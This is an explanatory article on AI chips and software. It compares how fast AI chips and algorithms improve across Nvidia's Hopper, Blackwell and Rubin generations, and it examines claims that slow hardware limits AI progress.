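# Chip progress and software progress in AI: how fast each moves, and whether slow chip generations hold AI back

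## What is claimed about chips, software and the pace of AI?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games, and most of those come from Nvidia. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium. A chip generation is a new design that a company sells as the successor to its last one. Nvidia's recent generations are Hopper (2022), Blackwell (2024) and Rubin (2026). The software that runs on the chips changes far more often, because a developer can alter a program in an afternoon, while a chip takes years to design and manufacture.

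Some researchers conclude that hardware sets a slow pace for the whole field. Their argument runs in three steps:

1. Each new chip generation brings only a modest gain over the last.
2. Software improves much faster than chips do.
3. Slow chips therefore limit how quickly AI can develop, and how often companies can renew their AI products.

Tim Dettmers, a specialist in running models at low numerical precision, states the first step most bluntly. In his 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he predicts that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully.

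Even if software improves much faster than chips, it does not follow that slow chips have brought AI to a crawl. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chips a dollar buys get 1.4 times faster each year, and that better algorithms cut the computation a task needs to a third each year. A developer on a flat budget then gets 4.2 times as much useful work done every year. If the developer also doubles the number of chips, the figure is 8.4.

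Suppose instead that algorithms improve no faster than chips, that the chip factories have sold out, and that finding a better algorithm takes thousands of trial runs, each of which needs chips. Chips would then hold back AI progress even though software isn't improving faster than they are. Economists of AI call this a compute bottleneck, meaning that more or better research effort yields little because there are too few chips to run the experiments on. In a middle case, software may be improving quickly only because researchers have had more and more chips to experiment with. Its lead over chips would then shrink once the supply of chips grew more slowly.

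### What an AI chip does all day

A neural network is stored as a long list of numbers called weights. To process a word, the computer turns it into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by a table of weights (a matrix), then multiplies the result by the next table, and so on through many layers. Nearly all language models today are transformers, a design from 2017. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* describes a transformer as a sequence of matrix multiplications with some simpler operations in between.

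Multiplying two tables of four rows and four columns gives sixteen results. Each result takes four multiply-and-add steps, so the whole job takes 64. No result depends on another, so a chip with enough arithmetic units can work on all sixteen at once. In 2017 Nvidia began adding units called Tensor Cores to its GPUs, and the first version did all 64 steps in one tick of the chip's clock, according to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary processors have far fewer arithmetic units, which is why AI moved to GPUs.

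Chips do this work in two settings, training and inference. In training, the developer produces a model from data. The model predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures how far off the prediction is, and the computer works back through the layers, adjusting each weight to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of pieces of text can occupy many thousands of chips for months, and the chips must constantly exchange results. In inference, the finished model runs for users. The weights no longer change, but the chip has to fetch them from memory again for every new piece of text the model writes.

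### The units

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is how many of them a chip can do per second. Compute is the amount of computation available or used, which people count in FLOP or in chips.

A chip's speed depends on precision, the number of bits that store each number. FP32, FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less memory and smaller circuits but are rounded more coarsely. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper chip, fits this rule. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, lists the H100's peak as about 495 trillion operations a second at 32 bits, 990 trillion at 16 and 1,980 trillion at 8. A sales chart that compares a new chip's FP4 speed with an old chip's FP16 speed therefore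 includes a fourfold gain from the change of format alone. One remedy is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so that changing the format doesn't change the score.

Memory bandwidth is how many bytes a second a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units, and it can matter more than FLOP/s. A single H100 moves about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it needs about 21 milliseconds to read every weight once in a model with 70 billion one-byte weights. The arithmetic, one multiplication and one addition per weight, takes about 0.07 milliseconds at peak speed. A chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would answer a single user no faster. Operators narrow the gap by handling many users' requests in one pass over the weights, but they never quite close it. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) therefore rates chips on memory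 and on communication between chips as well as on FLOP/s.

These are all peak figures from specification sheets. Epoch AI estimated that training runs reached 20% to 70% of peak speed, depending on the model and how engineers spread it over the chips.

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of chip price buys, so it can change even when the chip doesn't. Epoch AI's estimates of chip performance per dollar put the H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025, which raised its price-performance. Epoch AI values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include Nvidia's profit, which makes Google's and Amazon's chips look like better value by comparison. The measure also leaves out running costs. Our World in Data warns that the figures in its *GPU computational performance per dollar* exclude electricity, cooling and buildings.

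### Growth rates and doubling times

Researchers report the same trend sometimes as a yearly growth rate and sometimes as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at a steady rate. If it doubles every T years, then

yearly factor = 2^(1/T).

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the FP16 speed of Nvidia's fastest data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.32 years between 2007 and 2025. That works out to growth of about 69% a year.

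The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly sold AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, a yearly factor of 1.49. This gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.399, or about 1.7 years.

Gains per generation are harder to interpret because a generation has no fixed length. A chip twice as fast as its predecessor represents growth of 41% a year if the two came out two years apart, and 100% if they came out one year apart. A claim that the gain per generation is modest is therefore incomplete unless it includes how long a generation lasts.

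### Four things "hardware progress" can mean

"Chip progress" may refer to growth in speed per chip, speed per dollar, speed per watt, or the total stock of installed chips. Speed per chip matters to an engineer who wants to fit a model on fewer chips, with less traffic between them. A finance department looks at speed per dollar, and a company whose data centre cannot get a bigger power connection looks at speed per watt.

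The measured rate of chip progress depends on whether it accounts for price. In Epoch AI's comparison of two Nvidia chips, the GB300, a Blackwell chip that reached buyers in 2025, has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016. It also costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times the performance. Over nine years, that is growth of 80% a year in performance and 49% a year in performance per dollar. Performance per watt grew faster than performance per dollar in Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, because the price of the top chips rose 22.7% a year and their power rating only 8.6%.

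The total stock of computing capacity can grow without better chips if buyers order more. To add up different chips, analysts use the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's. For example, 100,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast as an H100 count as 250,000 H100-equivalents. The growth rate also depends on how speed is measured. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports growth of 4.6× in the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and 2.6× in plain 8-bit arithmetic.

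Someone can accept that speed per dollar rises slowly and still expect the world's computing power to rise fast. People who disagree about whether chips limit AI often disagree about which of these two quantities limits it.

### Two things "software progress" can mean

Systems software is the code that makes a given model run faster on a given chip without changing, in any important way, what the model computes. It controls when weights are loaded, how work is split across chips, and how the arithmetic units are kept busy while data is in transit. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads this kind of work at the cloud company, answered Dettmers by arguing that developers vastly underuse the chips they already have. The chip's peak speed limits how much systems software can help. If a training run reaches 20% of that peak, perfect systems software could make it five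 times as fast. If it reaches 70%, the most it could gain is a speedup of about 1.4 times. Any further speedup on the same chip requires changing the operations themselves.

Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a model needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. A better network design, cleaner training data or a better training recipe can all reduce the computation needed, and the gain has no specified maximum, as a chip's speed does. Researchers multiply the amount of computation by algorithmic efficiency and call the product effective compute. A developer with ten times the chips and an algorithm that needs a third of the computation has 30 times the effective compute.

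Gains from low precision could be credited to either hardware or software, because a model can run in FP4 only if the chip has FP4 circuits and somebody has found a method that tolerates the rounding. Falling prices also combine the two kinds of progress. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Comparing that with 49% a year for chips would count hardware on both sides, because the fall in price already includes better chips, along with better algorithms and economic forces.

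### Pretraining loss and scaling laws

Researchers need a metric to say how much AI improves when compute grows. One of the oldest is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. At each point, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, measured on text held back from training. A lower loss means better predictions.

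OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports losses on the company's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (the basis of the first ChatGPT), 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a 2026 model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the models gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. These improvements look small compared with the differences in what the models could do.

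Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which developers reward the model for good results on tasks. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training.

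Scaling laws are the regular patterns that researchers found when they trained models of many sizes and plotted the loss against the compute. A common form is

loss = floor + a × C^(−b),

where C is training compute, a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data, and the floor is the part of the text that no model could predict. OpenAI says it does not know where that floor lies for its own test data. The exponent b is small, and so the curve is smooth and slow. With b at 0.05, a value picked for illustration, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold removes 11% of what remains. Halving it takes about a million times the compute.

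Steady progress along a scaling curve requires compute to keep multiplying. If chips stop improving, further progress has to come from buying more of them or from algorithms that lower the whole curve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which does not look like slow progress along a fixed curve. OpenAI credits the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to AI doing the research. It has not published how much of the drop came from more compute and how much from better algorithms.

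## How much better is each new generation of AI chips?

Nvidia releases a new AI chip design roughly every two years. At the average pace since 2007, its best chip becomes about 2.8 times as fast and 1.5 times as expensive every two years, so a dollar buys about 1.9 times the speed. Memory bandwidth grows by a factor of about 1.7 in two years, so a dollar buys only about 12% more of it. A chip generation can therefore look modest or enormous depending on which figure is used.

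### Nvidia's record since 2007

Those multiples follow from growth rates that Del Sozzo and colleagues, of MIT's FutureTech group, worked out from the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. They took most technical figures from Nvidia's own documents and filled the gaps from online databases. For each quantity, such as speed or price, they fitted an exponential curve,

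Y = α × e^(βt),

where t is the year, α sets the starting level and β the rate of growth. The logarithm of such a curve is a straight line, so they could find β by ordinary linear regression. Yearly growth is then e^β − 1. For the FP16 speed of all 102 chips, β is about 0.48, which means growth of 62% a year and a doubling time of 1.43 years. Chips from before 2016 had no FP16 circuits, so the researchers used their FP32 speed instead.

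They ran the regression on all the chips, then again on the fastest chip of each year for which they could find a price.

| Yearly growth, 2007 to 2025 | All chips | Fastest chip of each year |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 speed | 62% | 69% |
| Memory size | 23% | 30% |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 30% |
| Price at release | 15% | 23% |
| Power rating | 5% | 9% |
| FP16 speed per dollar | 41% | 38% |
| FP16 speed per watt | 55% | 55% |
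| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 6% |

For the fastest chips, speed grows by a factor of 1.687 a year, price by 1.227, and power by 1.086. Speed per dollar therefore grows by a factor of about 1.38 a year (1.687 / 1.227), and speed per watt by 1.55 (1.687 / 1.086). Buyers of the fastest chip get more speed each year than other buyers do, but at slightly worse value, because its price also rises faster.

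Across all the chips, memory size doubles every 3.3 years and bandwidth every 3.4 years, less than half the pace of arithmetic speed. On the trend for the fastest chips, FP16 speed per dollar grows about 300-fold over 18 years, while bandwidth per dollar grows less than 3-fold. Performance per dollar has therefore improved far less than FLOP/s figures suggest when a chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, as an H100 does when it serves a single user.

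The per-dollar rates are the weakest part of the study. Nvidia rarely publishes prices for these chips, and large customers negotiate their own, so the researchers had to leave about a third of the chips out of the per-dollar calculations. They also did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes the gains look slightly smaller than they were. Nvidia quotes peak speeds at a clock rate that a chip can hold only briefly. The average also includes a one-time, roughly tenfold jump in FP16 speed, which came when Nvidia added FP16 circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. The next generation may not bring a similar jump.

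AMD's best chips have gained FP16 speed even faster than Nvidia's. In 2017 Nvidia's best chip was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's, but by 2025 AMD's was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's.

### What buyers' money has bought since 2023

A curve fitted to release dates gives a chip that hardly anyone bought the same weight as the H100. Epoch AI follows the spending instead. For each quarter from early 2023 to the end of 2025, it divides the total speed of the AI chips sold by the total price paid for them:

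performance per dollar = Σ (speed × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold).

The calculations cover 24 chips, most of them from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Huawei. Speed here means peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Prices are in 2025 dollars and cover the chip module but not the server.

A dollar bought about 560 billion bit-operations per second in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 trillion by the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

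Almost all of that rise came in the second half of the period. Until mid-2024, price-performance grew only 6% a year, because most buyers were buying the same chip at nearly the same price. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, made up about 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024. Sales of the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in Epoch AI's data, began late that year, and by the last quarter of 2025 the GB200 and GB300 together made up almost 80%. Over that stretch, price-performance roughly doubled each year. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more speed per dollar than those bought in 2024, which gave 23% more than those bought in 2023.

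The twelve quarters include only one change of chip generation, so the 49% depends heavily on where the series starts and ends. A series ending in June 2024 would show almost no improvement in hardware.

Epoch AI also scores each chip against an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000. For the last quarter of 2025, the GB200 scores 1.76, the GB300 2.33, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 and Google's TPU v6e 5.9. Google's apparent lead of a full generation or more depends on Epoch AI's prices, which include Nvidia's profit but not Google's. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 73.4% for its autumn quarter of 2025, so producing its goods cost it about 27 cents per dollar of sales. If that margin held for the GB300, the chip would score about 8.8 at cost, well above the TPU. This estimate is rough because the margin covers everything Nvidia sells and Google's cost includes its partners' profit. The advantage is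 real for Google itself, which does pay the lower price, but it is weak evidence of whose chip design is better.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin side by side

Nvidia lists peak speeds for each Rubin GPU of 50,000 trillion operations a second in FP4 for inference, 35,000 trillion in FP4 for training and 17,500 trillion in FP8. Tom's Hardware reported that, at the January 2026 launch, Nvidia put the FP4 speeds at 5 times the GB200's for inference and 3.5 times for training.

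Only the 3.5 compares like with like. The fivefold gain compares Rubin's speed with sparsity to Blackwell's speed without it. Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero. On earlier Nvidia chips it could double the speed if at least two of every four numbers were zero, a condition many models cannot meet. Nvidia marks the 50,000 as a "sparse" figure. Both multiples imply a GB200 speed of 10,000 trillion, and Del Sozzo and colleagues give 20,000 trillion for a Blackwell chip with sparsity, so the 10,000 trillion is the speed without it.

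Published comparisons can also understate the gain. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* lists Rubin as only 1.6 times as fast at FP8 as Blackwell Ultra, the 2025 upgrade of Blackwell. That implies about 10,000 trillion FP8 operations a second for Blackwell Ultra, but Del Sozzo and colleagues, working from Nvidia's specifications, list 4,500 trillion for the B300, a Blackwell Ultra chip. Using their figure, Rubin is nearly four times as fast.

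The table compares single GPUs, all without sparsity. "GB200" and "GB300" mean one GPU from those systems. The GB200's FP8 entry assumes that halving the bits doubles the speed, and the GB300's FP8 entry is the figure for the B300.

| | H100 | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Hopper, 2022 | Blackwell, 2024 | Blackwell Ultra, 2025 | Rubin, 2026 |
| FP4, trillion operations/s | no FP4 circuits | 10,000 | 15,000 | 35,000 |
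| FP8, trillion operations/s | 1,980 | about 5,000 | about 4,500 | 17,500 |
| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Speed × bits, H100 = 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 8.8 |
| Price per GPU | $26,000 | about $37,000 | about $42,000 | perhaps $60,000 to $70,000 |
| Speed per dollar, H100 = 1 | 1 | 1.76 | 2.33 | perhaps 3.3 to 3.8 |

The Blackwell prices are implied by Epoch AI's scores. Nvidia has not published a price for Rubin, so that column uses analysts' estimates. In June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein put the GPU at about $55,000, counting its high-bandwidth memory separately (卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*). Bernstein expects that memory to cost roughly $53 per gigabyte in 2027, or about $15,000 per GPU. Bank of America's analysts estimate only $18.40 per gigabyte, or about $5,300 per GPU (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Rack Estimated To Cost $21 Million*). Much of the uncertainty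 about Rubin's value for money comes from the price of memory.

A developer with $260 million to spend on chips alone could buy 10,000 H100s at $26,000 each, or about 6,150 GB300s. Each GB300 counts as 3.8 H100-equivalents, so the GB300s would provide about 23,300 H100-equivalents, or 2.33 times as much computing power. Total memory would rise from 800 terabytes to about 1,770.

Much of that gain depends on FP4. If the developer's model loses too much accuracy at 4 bits and has to run at 8, the 6,150 GB300s do the work of only about 14,000 H100s. That 40% gain is incremental for a chip three years newer.

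At $70,000 each, the same budget would buy about 3,700 Rubin GPUs, which match roughly 33,000 H100s in arithmetic speed. This time the gain is the same at FP8 and FP4, because Rubin's FP8 speed has caught up. But total memory falls to about 1,070 terabytes, well below the GB300s' total, because a Rubin GPU costs far more than a GB300 and has no more memory. The better choice between the two depends on whether the developer's model is limited by arithmetic or by memory.

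Bandwidth has grown faster than its long-run trend. Each Rubin GPU moves 19.2 trillion bytes a second (the figure at the January launch was 22 trillion), nearly six times as many as an H100. Even at $70,000, a Rubin GPU offers about twice as much bandwidth per dollar. That is an increase of around 20% a year over the four years between the two chips, compared with the 6% a year that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for the fastest chips since 2007.

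Power use has also grown more slowly than speed. Tom's Hardware puts a Rubin GPU at roughly 1.8 kilowatts, 0.4 kilowatts more than a Blackwell Ultra. Rubin does 2.3 times the FP4 arithmetic for about 1.3 times the power.

### The price of a whole rack

Large customers mostly buy Rubin in racks, which are cabinets that hold 72 GPUs along with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. The price of a rack has risen faster than the price of the GPU. Mujtaba reports that Bank of America estimates about $3 million for a Blackwell rack and $6 million for a Rubin one. *ИИ-стойка Nvidia Rubin Ultra будет стоить около 21 млн долларов* (MPAK, 2026) gives about $4 million for Blackwell Ultra and $6 million to $9 million for Rubin. Bernstein's own figure, as 卜 reports it, is $9.1 million, including about $3.2 million for memory and storage.

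A Rubin rack has 2.3 times the FP4 speed of a Blackwell Ultra rack. If the Rubin rack costs $6 million and the Blackwell Ultra rack costs $4 million, Rubin provides 56% more arithmetic per dollar. If the Rubin rack costs $9 million, the gain falls to about 4%.

The claim that a new generation brings a modest gain is quite plausible for Rubin if we measure peak arithmetic per dollar, include the cost of the whole rack and accept the higher price estimates. The gain on real work can be much larger. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, found that early Rubin samples running the DeepSeek R1 model gave 5 times the performance per dollar of a GB200 rack.

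Few buyers had Rubin by late 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Nvidia began shipping the racks to paying customers in August. It estimates that $20 billion of sales would mean roughly 180,000 to 290,000 GPUs if Nvidia sold them only in racks. Sales for the quarter to late October came to nearly $20 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), but this was less than a fifth of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue. Most of the money was still going to older products, chiefly Blackwell, so most of Rubin's effect on the average price-performance of new purchases was yet to come. Buyers may also have to pay more for Rubin later. Nvidia says it has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and it plans revised prices for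 its fiscal year 2028, which starts in early 2027.

### Why the estimates differ

The measured gain depends most on the choice of number format. From the H100 to Rubin, speed at FP16 or FP32 rose about fourfold, or 42% a year over four years. Multiplying speed by the number of bits gives an 8.8-fold gain, or 72% a year. Comparing Nvidia's headline FP4 figure for Rubin with the H100's FP8 speed gives a 25-fold gain, or 124% a year. All three results come from the same two specification sheets. The Our World in Data chart counts only FP32 speed, so it would show the smallest of these gains for Rubin, and Our World in Data warns that modern AI training typically uses faster formats.

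The fastest well-known estimate is Huang's law, named after Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang. In its 2024 version, AI speed rose 1,000 times in eight years, or 138% a year. This compares a 2016 chip that did 19 trillion FP16 operations a second with a Blackwell chip that does 20,000 trillion FP4 operations a second with sparsity. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and sparsity for a factor of two. Without them the gain is about 130 times, or 84% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to projecting the 138% rate forward, since designers cannot keep cutting the number of bits.

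Researchers also disagree about which chips to count. Epoch AI's earlier study of about 170 machine-learning devices from several makers found that FP16 speed grew 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues found 62%. Del Sozzo's group attributes the gap to the weight Epoch AI gave to seldom-used devices and to its separate tracking of Tensor Core and ordinary core speeds. Economists led by Martin Baily found growth of only 23% a year, but they included gaming and laptop cards and left out Tensor Cores.

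The studies nearly agree on how fast FP32 speed per dollar improves. Del Sozzo and colleagues find growth of 31% a year, and Epoch AI's hardware study finds 30%. Baily's group found that the cost of a given speed fell about 24% a year, so a dollar bought about 32% more speed each year. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including gaming cards, found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33% a year. The agreement makes sense if faster chips mostly cost more, because in a sample full of expensive data-centre GPUs, rapid price rises partly cancel the rapid gains in speed. I expect about 30% a year is a reasonable floor for chip progress per dollar, and that anything above it comes largely from AI software's move to shorter number formats.

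The choice between measuring progress by the best chip on sale and by the average chip bought matters most in years when a new generation arrives. The best chip improves on the day a new one is released, but the average improves only as factories deliver it. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series therefore stayed nearly flat through the first half of 2024, then climbed steeply in 2025 as Blackwell took over. The best-chip measure is closer to the experience of developers who get new chips first, and the average is closer to everyone else's.

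Some steps between AI chips are incremental and others are large. From the GB200 to the GB300, FP4 speed and memory both rose by half (TweakTown, *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server*, 2025), but speed per dollar rose only about 32%, and FP8 speed did not improve. In FP64, the 64-bit format common in physical simulation, Nvidia's fastest chips have been getting slower since the H100, because Nvidia has given priority to the short formats that AI uses. Speed per chip rose much more from Blackwell to Rubin. A Rubin GPU does 3.5 times the work of its Blackwell predecessor from two years before, at the same precision. Dettmers's prediction that GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully could therefore hold only for speed per dollar or for the chips that come after Rubin.

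Prices can also change without a new chip. The H100 became cheaper to buy between 2023 and 2025, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the price of a one-year H100 rental contract then rose 40% from its low in October 2025. A developer who signed at the higher price got about 29% less computing per dollar from the same chip than one who signed at the low.

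## Where do chip gains come from, and are they running out?

By Nvidia's count, its GPUs became 1,000 times faster at AI inference in the decade to 2023. Smaller transistors, the traditional source of progress in computing, contributed a factor of only 2.5. The other factors were 16, 12.5 and 2, and all four multiply to 1,000. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, gave this breakdown in a 2023 talk at Hot Chips, a conference for chip engineers. Merritt summarises it in *Heeding Huang's Law* on Nvidia's blog.

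| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | What limits a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4.0 | A number needs at least one bit |
| Specialised instructions | 12.5 | 3.6 | Little overhead is left to remove |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 1.3 | Each shrink takes longer and costs more |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | The model must contain enough zeros |

Chip performance rose a thousandfold in ten years, which means it doubled about every year. This trend is known as Huang's law. Moore's law, the older trend, came from repeatedly putting more and smaller transistors on a chip, whereas Huang's law combines several unrelated improvements, some of which work only once. Without the gain from using shorter numbers, the decade's rise would be 62.5-fold, or 51% a year. Without the gains from specialised instructions and skipping zeros as well, it would be 2.5-fold, or about 10%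 a year.

### How each source works

Multiplying two 32-bit numbers by long multiplication takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 small steps, while multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 64. A designer can therefore fit roughly 16 multipliers for 8-bit numbers in the space of one for 32-bit numbers. The wires and memory that feed each multiplier shrink by a factor of four, in proportion to the number of bits, which is largely why the H100's peak speed only quadruples from FP32 to FP8.

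Nvidia's chips have gone from 32-bit numbers to 4-bit ones in three halvings, and only two more would bring a number down to a single bit. A 4-bit number can take 16 values and a 2-bit number only four. Chips compensate by using one scale factor for each small block of numbers, and researchers have worked out which block sizes lose the least accuracy. Dettmers (2026) writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* that all the findings of his paper on this subject were eventually built into Blackwell's circuits. He left the field in August 2024, partly because he thought efficiency research was reaching diminishing returns.

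His lab has since gone well below 4 bits. Dettmers (2026), in *dlab Open Source Week*, reports running Qwen 3.6, a model with 35 billion weights, on a Mac at 1.5 bits per weight and 450 tokens a second. The weights would take up 70 gigabytes at 16 bits but take up less than 7 at 1.5. This saves storage but not arithmetic, because a Mac has no circuits for 1.5-bit multiplication and the program must expand the weights before using them. Smaller weights still help a chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory, so lower precision can still bring gains that don't show up in peak FLOP/s.

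Specialised instructions reduce the energy spent on the steps around each calculation. To add two numbers, a general-purpose processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, reads the numbers from a small store on the chip, adds them and writes back the result. The addition itself uses only a small part of the energy. A matrix instruction, such as those Tensor Cores carry out, needs one fetch and one decode for dozens of multiplications. Dally says such instructions make GPUs as efficient as dedicated accelerators, which can do little besides matrix arithmetic. But the overhead per multiplication is now small, so instructions that cover larger blocks of numbers save little more. Another gain of this size would probably need a new operation that dominates AI models as matrix multiplication does now.

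Skipping zeros helps only models that contain enough of them. A chip could skip three of every four numbers instead of two, but developers would then have to train models that tolerate even more zeros.

In Dally's account, transistors went from a 28-nanometre manufacturing process to a 5-nanometre one. Those names are closer to brand names than real lengths. If they were real lengths, about 31 times as many transistors would fit in the same area, though density is not the same as speed. Until the mid-2000s, each shrink also lowered the voltage a transistor needed, so a chip with more and faster transistors ran no hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who co-wrote the 1974 paper that described it. Voltages then stopped falling in step with transistor size, and heat now limits how many transistors can switch at once. Manufacturers can still shrink transistors,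 but the time between process generations is growing, as John Hennessy, a pioneer of processor design, shows in his 2026 lecture slides at Stanford.

Dally himself expected Huang's law to continue. He pointed to simpler number formats, more sparsity, and better circuits for memory and communication.

### More silicon, more power, faster memory

Dally's list stops at Hopper. Much of the gain since then has come from bigger packages, higher power and better memory.

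The machines that print circuits can expose only about 8.6 square centimetres at a time, which limits the size of a die, a single piece of silicon. The H100's die is already close to that limit, at 8.1. Since Blackwell, Nvidia has joined two dies in one package, which explains a good part of Blackwell's advantage. A GB200 GPU is about five times as fast in FP4 as an H100 is in FP8. Shorter numbers account for a factor of 2 and the second die for another 2, which leaves only about 1.26 for everything else. Nvidia can keep adding dies, but it has to pay for each one, so this raises speed per chip much more than speed per dollar.

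Rubin's gain looks healthier than Blackwell's. Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as the GB200 with the same number of dies (two) and the same number format (FP4). By Nvidia's count, it has 1.6 times as many transistors as Blackwell, 336 billion compared with 208 billion. The remaining factor of about 2.2 presumably comes from design changes, such as giving more of the silicon to matrix arithmetic and running it at higher clock speeds.

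Power has risen too, from 0.7 kilowatts for an H100 to about 1.8 for a Rubin GPU. Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast ordinary processors in the best years of Moore's law with GPUs, whose buyers have generally had to accept higher energy use and higher prices to get more speed. Still, power explains only part of the gain, since Rubin draws 2.6 times as much as the H100 and is 8.8 times as fast, with each operation weighted by its number of bits.

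Most of these chips keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each wire. An H100 has five stacks with 1,024 data wires each. Rubin has eight stacks, and the new HBM4 standard doubled the wires per stack to 2,048. Rubin therefore has 3.2 times as many wires, and each runs about 1.8 times as fast, which gives it nearly six times the bandwidth. It can read 70 billion one-byte weights in 3.6 milliseconds, while an H100 needs 21.

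Reiner Pope, who runs a chip start-up, said of HBM that "it's not getting hugely better" while explaining, in the interview *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*, why models struggle to handle ever longer texts. That is a fair description of capacity in the latest step, since a Rubin GPU has no more memory than Blackwell Ultra, but bandwidth rose about 2.4-fold between the two chips.

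### Dettmers's case that GPUs have stopped improving

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that smaller transistors help much more with arithmetic than with moving data to where the arithmetic happens. His example is cache, the fast memory on the processor itself. All levels of cache use the same kind of circuit, but the larger ones are slower because they sit farther from the arithmetic units. He says that almost all of a modern chip's area goes to memory, and that engineers could easily build a chip that does 10 exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second), but no memory could supply data fast enough to keep it busy.

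Measurements support most of Dettmers's argument, since memory bandwidth per dollar has grown far more slowly than arithmetic speed per dollar. But he overstates the case when he says that the cost of moving data grows with the square of the distance. The delay along a plain wire does grow that way, but designers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length. More importantly, the difficulty of moving data makes a chip's progress depend on better memory but does not stop it. Between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin, memory bandwidth grew about as much as FP4 speed.

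He also claims that GPUs "maxed out in performance per cost around 2018", and that later gains came from features that a designer can add only once. He lists 16-bit precision, Tensor Cores, HBM, the TMA (a unit in Hopper chips that copies blocks of data without occupying the rest of the GPU), 8-bit precision and 4-bit precision.

Taken literally, Dettmers's claim that progress stopped in 2018 is wrong. Ponce (2026), in *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago*, charts 51 GPUs and finds that speed per dollar rose roughly 100-fold between 2008 and 2023, or 36% a year, with the steepest rise in the AI era. Epoch AI's spending figures show 49% a year after that. Dettmers probably means that progress stopped apart from the new features. Dally's accounting partly supports this, since smaller transistors alone gave about 10% a year while the prices of data-centre GPUs rose 15%. But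 2018 isn't a turning point on that reading either, because Nvidia had already shipped the first three features on the list by the end of 2017, so earlier progress also depended on new features.

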